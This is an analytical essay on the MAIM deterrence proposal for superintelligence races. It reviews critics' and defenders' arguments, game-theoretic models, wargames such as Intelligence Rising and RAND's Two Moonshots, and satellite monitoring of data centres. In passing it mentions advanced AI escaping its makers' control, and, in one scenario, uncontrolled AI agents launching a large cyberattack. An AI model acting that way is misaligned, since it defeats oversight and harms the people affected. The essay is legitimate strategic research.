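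Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. Threats tied to a recursion would encourage the state to choose less dangerous methods, and protecting its project would take money that could have gone to research. If it ignored every warning and rejected every request for inspections, its rivals would at least know that it intended to continue. These benefits come from slowing an opponent and learning its intentions, so they would exist even if deterrence had failed. Hendrycks and Khoja also don't expect a state to press on regardless of the consequences once it anticipates its rivals' response, which is a judgement about how governments behave.

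Abecassis thinks a delay would not be enough to deter a state that believes its survival depends on superintelligence. The deterring state would have to rely on the top rung of the ladder, and MAIM would deter by punishment rather than denial. This would make the threat more frightening but also more likely to start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar risk from hardening. If better security and surveillance made AI projects very resistant to hackers and insiders, MAIM would depend solely on threats of missile attack, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

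### Deterring the saboteur

A builder can also threaten to retaliate, which Wildeford and Delaney consider the biggest problem for MAIM's credibility. They point out that the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that before disabling American data centres with a cyberattack, and even more so before hitting one with a missile. Its leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

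Hendrycks and Khoja rely on much the same American threat when they argue that vague red lines work. If that threat can protect the power grid, it may also protect a large AI project, which would make the rival's threat of sabotage much weaker. Defenders of MAIM could reply that a data centre far from any city, as the 2025 paper recommends, is a less vital target than the grid. Mueller mentions the opposite tactic of placing valuable assets near civilians so that an attack on the assets looks more likely to escalate.

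Mueller thinks nuclear weapons do much to discourage large attacks, and that crippling the American AI industry by physical force would take more than a few strikes with low casualties. There must be some threshold below which an attack carries little or no risk of a nuclear response, but neither side can be sure where it is. A state that expects to stay hidden is very hard to deter with threats of retaliation. This worries Mueller, whose subject is how to prevent attacks on AI projects, but it helps MAIM, because it makes threats from the lower rungs of its escalation ladder believable. However, attacks small or subtle enough to hide also tend to do less damage.

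The leading state might not be able to deter sabotage by threatening to wreck the attacker's AI programme in return. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might be quite willing to sacrifice its own programme to destroy a more advanced one. The leader would then have to threaten greater harm, and the attacker might doubt that the leader would go to war over a damaged data centre. This gives the trailing state an advantage in limited sabotage, at least until one side escalates.

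Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could try to escape MAIM by committing in advance to massive retaliation, hardening its projects, and hiding their progress so that China wouldn't know when or where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a MAIM standoff with no agreement on red lines or escalation. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their piece, called the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and thought it plausible, though destabilising. The defender thereby concedes that a superpower might make its projects safe from sabotage without burying them, if its rivals believed the threat.

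### What leaders would have to believe

States' willingness to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival depends on how much they fear superintelligence. James Fearon, whose account of preventive war Hendrycks and colleagues cite, argues in the same volume as Mueller that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A nuclear state with properly arranged forces would remain extremely hard to conquer, and it could answer threats over very important matters by raising the risk of nuclear war. Even an overwhelming lead in AI would therefore give a country limited power over China or the United States. If Chinese leaders agreed, they would have much less reason to risk a war by attacking American data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think instead that a state with superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Nobody can test either claim in advance, and Mueller stresses that the decision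 to attack will depend on what leaders believe.

China could also let American companies do the expensive pioneering, steal or copy the results, and count on being better at putting them to use. In that case, Mueller notes, sabotage would be counterproductive and spying would come first. The commenter who wrote of effective hardening argued that stealing a model's weights is itself a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two states. This stretches the term a long way, because although theft may remove the motive for sabotage, it leaves the leading state's project intact and creates a second copy of a dangerous model.

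In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash study the conditions that could tempt a state into such a war, and they rate its likelihood much lower than Hendrycks and colleagues do. Wildeford and Delaney argue that governments now regard training AI as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as unthinkable, and that MAIM would require them to change their minds on both. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change to fit strategic realities, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also say that spies and military hackers need little persuasion to prepare attacks on a rival's technology. This is a good reason to expect states to prepare attacks, but a president would still have to approve carrying them out.

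The last condition on the checklist is that the leaders under threat respond to costs and benefits. Abecassis notes in MAIM's favour that governments are often averse to risk, so a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter them even if the expected payoff were good. But fear can have the opposite effect. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they thought their situation was desperate. Abecassis adds that a government might let private companies continue because it is afraid of losing its chance to win if it intervenes. Politicians could also be accused of giving in to blackmail if they slowed AI down because of a Chinese threat.

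Delaney has tried to put numbers on the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. Raising each estimate by ten points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten points gives 15 percent. Delaney also allows that the United States might choose not to race, or at least not visibly, if it anticipated this.

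### The comparison with mutual assured destruction

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work. They find four missing from MAIM and the other three in doubt.

| Feature of MAD | Wildeford and Delaney's view of MAIM |
| --- | --- |
| A nuclear launch is a clear red line | Missing: gradual AI progress contains no such event |
| The target can see the attack coming | Missing: a state might hide a project, or rivals might misjudge its power |
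| The target knows who attacked | Missing: advanced AI could imitate another country's methods |
| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | In doubt: nobody knows what future AI attacks could disable |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | In doubt: sabotage can fail, and builders can repair or move a project |
| Owners are unlikely to lose control of the weapons | In doubt: an advanced AI might escape control |
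| Both sides understand the situation | Missing: governments do not yet think in these terms |

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this judges MAIM as if it were retaliation, when it is a form of preemption that needs neither a second strike nor attribution. The commenter who discussed effective hardening similarly said that some of the comparison seems to treat MAIM as a theory about attacks by AI, when it concerns attacks on AI projects.

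This means the threat doesn't require attribution or the ability to survive a first strike. It still requires a clear red line, a visible attack, near-certain success and a shared understanding, which matter more to a state that has to act first. Under MAD, a government that suspects an attack can wait until it is sure, because its submarines would survive the attack. A government that relies on MAIM can't wait as safely. According to Mazarr, a rival that reached superintelligence before it was sabotaged could then prevent the sabotage.

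*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same contrast in a formal model. In a nuclear standoff, the more damage retaliation would do, the larger the prize needed to justify a first strike. In the model's AGI race, this restraint is absent because the loser can't retaliate.

The reply thus defends MAIM as a threat by giving up the part of the analogy that explained why MAD was stable. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this, since they call the comparison pedagogical and say their case depends on features specific to AI. The commenter agreed that poor visibility and unreliable attacks make MAIM less stable than MAD. In the commenter's view, states would eventually have to deal with both, but neither was a serious problem while security was terrible and there were few leading data centres.

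Both countries remain somewhat vulnerable to sabotage. If China sabotages an American project, the United States can still sabotage China's, so China can't easily cripple its rival and then race ahead alone. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China tried to do both. The threat of retaliation discourages either country from using sabotage to win the race, and it gives both a reason to accept a joint slowdown. It offers much less protection against a state that secretly gets far enough ahead to be safe from retaliation.

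### The hair-trigger problem

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr based their most serious warning on this uncertainty about timing. In the passage that Mazarr quotes from their commentary, they argued that because neither country could know when the critical moment had arrived, each would watch the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity, which could result in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

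A state that strikes too early may start a conflict over an ordinary data centre, but if it waits for proof, it may be too late to stop its rival. The more its leaders fear being late, the weaker the evidence they will be willing to act on. Their rival knows this, so it has a reason to hide its work or finish it quickly, which weakens the evidence further.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict. But they say that any race to superintelligence has this problem, and that critics are blaming MAIM for a danger it tries to reduce. They argue that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do nothing to cooperate. A country such as Russia, with a weak AI programme, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. With MAIM, states would at least have talked about red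 lines, agreed on milder responses and begun inspections.

The answer is convincing if governments would fear a rival's superintelligence and think of sabotage even if no one had proposed a doctrine, and less convincing otherwise. Mazarr reports that neither American nor Chinese officials seem to expect a sudden moment of decisive defeat, and Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military power of AGI to a nervous rival. A doctrine under which both governments prepare for such a moment could create some of the fear it is meant to manage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with an unregulated race between frightened states, while the RAND researchers compare it with a slower competition in which the fear may never become so acute.

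The proposal to leave AI projects exposed to sabotage answers the hair-trigger problem better than the claim that every race has it. A state has less reason to attack today if it is confident it could still stop a rival's project next month. This works only if a recursion is slow enough that waiting another month is safe, and if both states trust that the projects will stay exposed. The state building the AI must also accept that a rival could ruin its most valuable industry at any time.

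Some of the RAND critics have since argued for the opposite approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient, so that a rival would gain little by attacking it. This would give the United States less reason to fear an attack, but it would also leave China less able to stop an American project that it feared. Mueller wrote in 2025 that a state can't both protect itself as much as possible to deter its rivals and remain as vulnerable as possible to reassure them.

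## What game-theoretic models and simulation exercises show

Hardening an AI project lowers the chance that sabotage will stop it. Whether a threat of sabotage deters depends on this chance and on what each side stands to gain or lose. The following example uses simple arithmetic to show how high the chance has to be. The example and its numbers are the author's own.

### How reliable sabotage has to be

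Suppose a state is deciding whether to race to superintelligence. If it races and wins, it gains G. Its rivals maim the project with probability s, and then it loses C. If it holds back, it gains and loses nothing. Racing is worth (1 − s)G − sC on average, so a state that goes by the average will hold back only when

s > G / (G + C)

If the prize G is 100 and the state's loss C from a maiming attack is 10, its rivals need a 91 percent chance of success to deter it. If C is 100, they need only a 50 percent chance. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to G, so multiplying both by a thousand leaves it unchanged. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by suffering an attack, which implies that C is close to zero. The threshold would then be close to 100 percent, and only near-certain sabotage would deter the state.

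Holding back has a cost too, because the rival may win instead. If the state sees an even chance of a rival victory that would cost it 100, restraint costs it 50 on average. Call this cost L. The state now compares racing with a loss of L, and the threshold becomes

s > (G + L) / (G + C)

With L at 50 and C at 10, the formula gives 136 percent, so no level of sabotage would deter the state. The table gives other cases, all with a prize of 100.

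| Loss from a maiming attack (C) | Cost of holding back (L) | Chance of success that rivals need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 91% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 50 | 75% |
| 200 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 50 | No chance is high enough |

Deterrence is impossible whenever L is larger than C, because the state would then rather race and suffer sabotage than not race at all. This makes sense if sabotage only delays projects, since a delayed racer may still keep its rival from winning. It makes less sense if sabotage ends the project and the rival can still win. The racer would then lose L as well as C, and the threshold would be (G + L) / (G + C + L), or 94 percent, which is very demanding but not impossible to meet.

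If rivals threaten only the AI project, C can't exceed the value of the state's chips, its buildings and its income from selling AI services. With L at 50, rivals whose sabotage works half the time would need to threaten a loss of 200, twice the value of the prize. If leaders think the prize is world dominance, the loss of data centres will be far too small to deter them. The threat would have to extend beyond AI, as Abecassis also concluded.

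The mutual part of MAIM helps deterrence by lowering L. If a state that holds back is 90 percent sure it could stop its rival's project, the chance of a rival victory falls from 50 percent to 5 percent, and L falls from 50 to 5. With C at 10, the threshold is then 95 percent, so deterrence is possible again, but only with very reliable sabotage. L rises again if the rival hardens its projects.

Fear of an accident can also lower the threshold. Suppose the state thinks a successful race has a 20 percent chance of ending in a loss of control, which it values at -300. The prize is then worth only 20 on average, and with C at 10 and no loss from holding back, the threshold falls from 91 percent to 67 percent. But the rival's project carries the same risk, which adds to L.

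### Models in which states can sabotage

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. In the simplest version, each chooses once, and their economies grow fastest if they cooperate. But Root structures the game as a prisoner's dilemma, so each player does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The equilibrium is therefore mutual sabotage.

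Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each country gains 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, the saboteur gains 4 and the victim gains nothing. Each country then does better by sabotaging, whether its rival cooperates (4 instead of 3) or sabotages (1 instead of 0). This result depends on the assumption that a country gains more by sabotaging a cooperative rival than by cooperating. If being caught reduced a lone saboteur's gain from 4 to 2, mutual restraint would be stable as well as mutual sabotage.

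Root's result supports the claim that states have reason to sabotage each other's AI projects more strongly than the claim that the threat of sabotage will keep them from racing. MAIM is meant to make attacks rare, but they happen in Root's equilibrium. To deter a rival from racing, a state has to threaten to sabotage its project if it races and to leave the project alone if it doesn't. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, neither country sees the other's choice before making its own, so neither can reward restraint by holding off sabotage.

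Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each makes the competition less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps people cooperate. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) explains that cooperation can last if the game has no known end and the players care enough about the future, since each can punish a betrayal later. If everyone knows which round is the last, both players betray in that round because nobody can punish them afterward. Expecting this, they also betray in the round before, and so on back to the first. A race to AGI may resemble this second kind of game, because the winner could end the competition.

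Cooperation returns in Root's final version, which adds risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that doesn't do what its makers intend. These shared dangers could lead the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation out of fear of the technology rather than fear of a rival's sabotage.

In a cruder argument against MAIM, the "jackpot jinx", each country can develop AI at a moderate pace, race for superintelligence, or attack the rival's project. The winner of the race gets a potentially infinite payoff, so racing is always better than moderate development. In the threshold formula, if G grows without limit while C stays fixed, the required chance of sabotage approaches 100 percent.

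But a state that believed the prize was infinite would also ignore the threat of nuclear war as long as it had any chance of winning, and governments don't usually reason like that. If the prize is large but finite, a large enough punishment can still deter. The argument also doesn't specify the loser's payoff, which could be anything from disaster to a share of almost unlimited wealth. A state that expected a share would have much less reason to race or attack.

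Mazarr thinks that fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for vastly greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. If he is right, the payoff from advanced AI, G, is smaller than the models assume. Weaker threats could then deter AI projects, but states would also have less reason to make them.

### A race model without sabotage

In Abraham and colleagues' own model, two countries choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI. That country receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. Accelerating is the best choice, whatever the other country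 does, when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 percent, the left side equals 20. When c is 10, a country that accelerates alone can expect 70, compared with 60 if both stay at the baseline. Both therefore accelerate, and each ends up with 50. When c is 30, accelerating alone brings 50 instead of 60, so neither country wants to be the first to speed up. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still do the same, because it gets 30 by keeping up and 10 by staying behind. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, in which either mutual restraint or a race can last once both countries have settled on it.

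The countries in this model can't sabotage each other, but a threat of sabotage might change their incentives. Suppose c is 10 and each country interferes with any accelerated project it finds, which cuts the accelerating country's chance of being first from 75 percent to 60 percent. Accelerating alone would then yield 58, less than the 60 from mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game.

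In this extension, which is not Abraham and colleagues' own, the sabotage requirement is far lower than the 91 percent in the first example, because a country that holds back keeps developing AI and still has an even chance of winning. The case for MAIM is therefore stronger if the red line forbids only a reckless method, such as unsupervised recursion, and allows ordinary competition. Such a red line also requires rivals to tell an accelerated project from a baseline one.

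Abraham and colleagues also study a longer game in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Restraint is harder to sustain when AGI seems close. With the numbers above and c at 10, restraint holds only if the baseline pace returns more per round than accelerating alone would. The difference has to be about 1.1 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and 10 if the chance is 50 percent. An arrangement that worked for years could therefore fail once superintelligence seemed close, which is when MAIM would matter most.

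In November 2026, Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In Abraham and colleagues' model, that is true if the shared risk outweighs the advantage of going first and each country trusts the other to hold back. Neither would then need a threat of sabotage to make restraint worthwhile, although the ability to sabotage might make trust easier. Much therefore depends on how dangerous the two governments think superintelligence is, which can't be determined by game theory.

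### Intelligence Rising

Human players in simulation exercises can make choices that no modeller specified in advance. The largest published body of evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about a race to what its designers call radically transformative AI, which includes AGI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

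Two teams represent governments, normally the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its research effort, and can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then determines the outcome, often by rolling dice. Most games had eight to 12 players, who came from university courses, think tanks, student groups, AI companies and elsewhere. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and worry about AI risk. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

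Theft of other players' model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. In "quite a few games", the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching transformative AI. The attacker was usually a government working with a company from its own country. For example, China and Tencent might launch a joint cyberattack on Alphabet's research, hoping to halt it or steal the results. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons.

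Gruetzemacher and colleagues say only that there were "quite a few" attacks. That description is based partly on memory, because facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The evidence is enough to show that trailing players often saw an attack as a reasonable move, but not to estimate how likely an attack would be.

All 43 games took place before Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM, so no player was following their doctrine, and the games are a rough test of the claim that MAIM is the default condition. The trailing side did attack, as the claim implies. But the leading side often kept racing until it was attacked, and no team ready to deploy transformative AI chose to wait over safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Without a doctrine or agreed red lines, the prospect of sabotage did not reliably restrain the players.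 Hendrycks and colleagues might answer that this is why they want states to make the threat explicit.

The facilitators think that runners-up felt justified in attacking because they saw a rival's AI as a threat to their country's existence. They came to regard an agreement guaranteeing each government's autonomy after the race as critical to a good outcome. In the first example's terms, such an agreement would lower L, the cost of letting the other side win. However, it would have to bind the winner once the winner no longer needed to keep its word, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to ensure this.

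Agreements to slow down were rare and fragile. When the players reached one, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with large research resources cheated. These games ended in a sudden collapse of trust and sometimes in conflict.

The facilitators found that building up cyber power could be more destabilizing than building up armed forces, perhaps because armies grow in public and teams could prepare cyberattacks in secret. This complicates the 2025 paper's advice to develop better cyberattacks so that leaders don't have to resort to missiles. Players did seem to feel that cyberattacks broke fewer norms than physical force. But developing better cyberattacks may make attacks more likely as well as less destructive, because leaders are more willing to use them and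 rivals can't see them being prepared.

Attacks on the supply of chips had limited effects. In around a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly because of chips, and seized the island's leading chip factories. This set Western companies back a long way, but AI progress continued and relations between the two countries got worse.

### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND's exercises on AGI have a narrower format. In each, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing senior American officials who advise the president during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies first report that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for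 government support.

This is close to the situation MAIM addresses, and the participants disagreed over what to do. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who believed AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

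Abraham and colleagues' model assumes that both countries assess the risks and benefits in the same way. In Two Moonshots, people who played the same government and received the same briefing could not agree on those risks and benefits. A rival predicting whether Washington would carry out a threat of sabotage might therefore need to know which advisers the president listened to. This uncertainty could make the rival cautious, or lead it to expect an attack when none was planned.

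*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report, describes four runs of another scenario, in which participants faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. In the second half, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a builder can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it, but after an attack the victim has to decide whether to retaliate and against whom. Covert sabotage of an AI project could lead to a war with the wrong country, or make a loss of control look like an enemy attack.

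Nobody in these exercises played China, so they can show what might tempt American officials to sabotage a Chinese project, but not how China would respond to the threat of sabotage or to an attack.

### Sabotage that slows both sides

Abecassis bases his observation that sabotage slowed AI projects without stopping them on two further exercises, which he calls Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027 in his essay for MIRI. (The first may be Intelligence Rising, in which case his evidence overlaps with the facilitators'.) The two sides commonly used covert methods and settled into a fairly stable pattern. Even physical strikes had not halted AI development in the games he had seen, though he notes that his sample is limited. In at least one other wargame, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power for AI, so some players are willing to attempt a halt or something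 close to one.

If sabotage slows both projects by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead. Suppose one country is 10 months from superintelligence, its rival is 16 months away, and sabotage slows both to 70 percent of their normal speed. The leader now needs about 14 months and the rival about 23, so the gap has grown from six months to almost nine. The rival would finish first only if it did much more damage than it suffered.

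This kind of mutual sabotage would still give governments a few more months, and gaining time is part of what Hendrycks and Khoja want from MAIM. But it would be a continuous low-level conflict, not deterrence, because both sides would have come to tolerate the attacks. Neither would have much reason to accept inspections unless the damage got worse.

### Invented payoffs and painless defeats

In Root's model, countries sabotage each other because he gave them the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In Abraham and colleagues' model, whether countries race or hold back depends on the values of A, B, x and c. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the models are most useful for checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For instance, if losing the race would be worse than any attack on a data centre, and a sabotaged project could recover in time to prevent that loss, then threats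 against data centres alone would not deter.

Game designers make similar choices less visibly. The designers of Intelligence Rising deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, although real progress later proved closer to the game's pace than they had thought. They also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The many games that turned into races are therefore weak evidence that the world will do the same. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. That may well be true, but it was the moderator's judgement and not a response to anything a Chinese government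 did.

Many of the attacks in Intelligence Rising came at the end, as one side was about to win, which is another reason for caution. A team that launches a strike in the last ten minutes doesn't have to live through the retaliation. This probably makes players more willing to attack than real leaders would be. On the other hand, leaders have started wars because they feared their country was about to lose its independence, and players don't feel that fear.

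Who plays each side also matters. Most players in the Intelligence Rising games came from Europe and the United States, and they were less comfortable playing China. They tended to portray its government as consistent and careful about AI safety, which may reflect what they hoped or assumed. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation, unrelated to AI, in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. An escalation ladder works only if both sides interpret its lower rungs the same way, and games played mostly by Westerners could easily fail to reveal such a misunderstanding.

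Smith and colleagues make a modest case for games as a way to explore a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are related. A direct test of MAIM would need a different design. Organisers could run the same scenario many times and tell half the groups beforehand that each government had threatened to sabotage any recursion. Chinese and American players would represent their own countries, and play would continue for several turns after the first attack. The number of runs need not be an obstacle, since RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that its centre has run hundreds of simulations.

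## Whether a rival's AI project can be watched and stopped

MAIM works only if rivals can detect a dangerous AI project in time and can disable it. Both conditions depend largely on buildings, chips and security, so there is more public evidence about them than about what leaders would decide in a crisis.

### What outsiders can see

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, maintains a public database of them based on satellite images, permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts look for outdoor cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then confirmed the site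 by comparing its buildings with those of an Amazon data centre in Indiana. They can also estimate the computers' power use from the number and type of cooling units. Epoch thinks these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, because they also have spies and intercepted messages.

It is much harder to tell what happens inside a data center. Epoch AI often doesn't know which company is using a site, because cloud providers keep many of their rental deals secret. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind's computing power between one million and 2.5 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between AI research, cloud customers and other work.

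In March 2026, Iran attacked three Amazon data centre sites. Iranian state media claimed that the one in Bahrain had supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. But *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites ran any military work. Iran could find and hit the buildings without knowing what that would achieve.

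Chinese projects are harder to study from public sources than American ones. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that maps Epoch's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then in the database were Chinese, which it attributes to the limits of open sources. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, researchers have a reasonably good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power it rents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses the computing power it rents unless providers have to identify their customers.

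### Arnold's four problems

Counting data centres may not show how close a rival is to superintelligence. In an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold describes four obstacles to the monitoring that MAIM requires.

Chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of AI progress. A state could have plenty of all three and use them for shopping sites and chatbots, and Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers' work. A state could also make great progress with modest hardware if its researchers found better algorithms, model designs or ways to learn from less data, none of which would show up in satellite photographs.

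Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems step by step, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less to develop than leading American models, which DeepSeek credited partly to advances in algorithms. The release shocked financial markets. Arnold quotes a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise.

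R1 is only partial evidence that a rival could leap ahead in secret. DeepSeek had shown a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024 and published a detailed report on the underlying model in December, so anyone following the company had some warning. R1 also caught up with strong American models but did not pull ahead of them. It does show that a country with fewer chips can be much closer to the leading models than its hardware suggests. Outsiders were still unsure about DeepSeek's hardware more than a year later. After the company released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, Cunningham examined in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* whether it had trained the model on Huawei's chips.

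Progress may also be too fast for spies to follow. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a slower recursion, but even then, any delay in discovering it would leave less time for sabotage.

Development is spread across at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, by Arnold's count, some of them with several sites, and more in allied countries. Any of them might start a recursion. He thinks spying is easier for China for now, because American laboratories are badly protected and American society is open. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps American analysts, but they have close ties to their government and are probably much harder to infiltrate.

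Finally, spying can provoke a rival. An agent who learns how advanced a laboratory's work is may also steal its methods, and the laboratory cannot tell which the agent came for. Both states would therefore have reason to increase secrecy, and perhaps to spread false information that made their projects look less advanced. The Cold War superpowers tolerated a good deal of spying, but a summit in Paris collapsed in 1960 after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

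Arnold regards MAIM as a useful starting point and recommends tracking more indicators, including talent and energy, and setting clear thresholds for action. More indicators would help with surprises like R1 but less with speed or secrecy, and each new one can produce false alarms.

### False alarms

Suppose the United States watches Chinese AI projects for signs of a bid for dominance. The numbers in this example are invented. Out of 1,000 projects, 50 are dangerous, so the probability of danger before anyone looks (the prior) is 5 percent. American analysts raise an alarm about 90 percent of the dangerous projects and, by mistake, about 10 percent of the harmless ones. They raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so the probability that an alarm means a real danger is

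45 / (45 + 95) = 32 percent

Suppose that Chinese domination would do the United States 100 units of harm, that an attack would do it 20 units through retaliation and lost trade, and that an attack always works. If the probability of danger is p, waiting does 100p units of harm on average, so attacking does less harm whenever p is above 20 percent. An alarm raises p to 32 percent, so the United States attacks, and about two in three of these attacks hit a project that posed no danger.

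In this example, even careful people who calculate correctly can attack by mistake, because dangerous projects are rare and losing would be so much worse than a mistaken attack. Arnold gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service while American officials conclude that it is surging ahead. Analysts can also make technical errors, as Epoch's did when they calculated that a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin had a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts because they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. They corrected the figure after realising that it was unrealistic for a building of that size, which might be harder to do during a crisis.

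Better evidence would make alarms much more reliable. If inspections cut the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 2 percent, an alarm would be right 70 percent of the time. If the rate stayed at 10 percent, waiting for a second, independent source that was equally reliable would make an alarm right 81 percent of the time. But the United States would then miss 19 percent of dangerous projects instead of 10 percent, and it would lose time waiting.

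The decision to attack depends as much on what the attacker would lose as on the evidence. If the United States could sabotage a project covertly at a loss of only 3, it would have reason to do so whenever the danger was above 3 percent. That is below the prior, so it would attack projects before it had any evidence against them. The lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder may therefore make mistakes less harmful but more common. By contrast, if attacks worked only half the time, the threshold for attacking would rise from 20 percent to 40 percent, and a single alarm would no longer justify an attack. Doubts about whether sabotage works weaken the threat as a deterrent, but also make a state slower to carry it out.

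### How many sites an attacker would have to disable

The 2025 paper refers to the "relative ease" of cyber espionage and sabotage against a rival's project. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

There are many important sites, but a few are much bigger than the rest. In late November 2026, Epoch's database covered 99 AI data centres, whose computers could draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. The five largest, all in the United States, accounted for 28 percent of that.

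| Data centre | Owner | Power for computing (megawatts) | Computing power (H100-equivalents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, with Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

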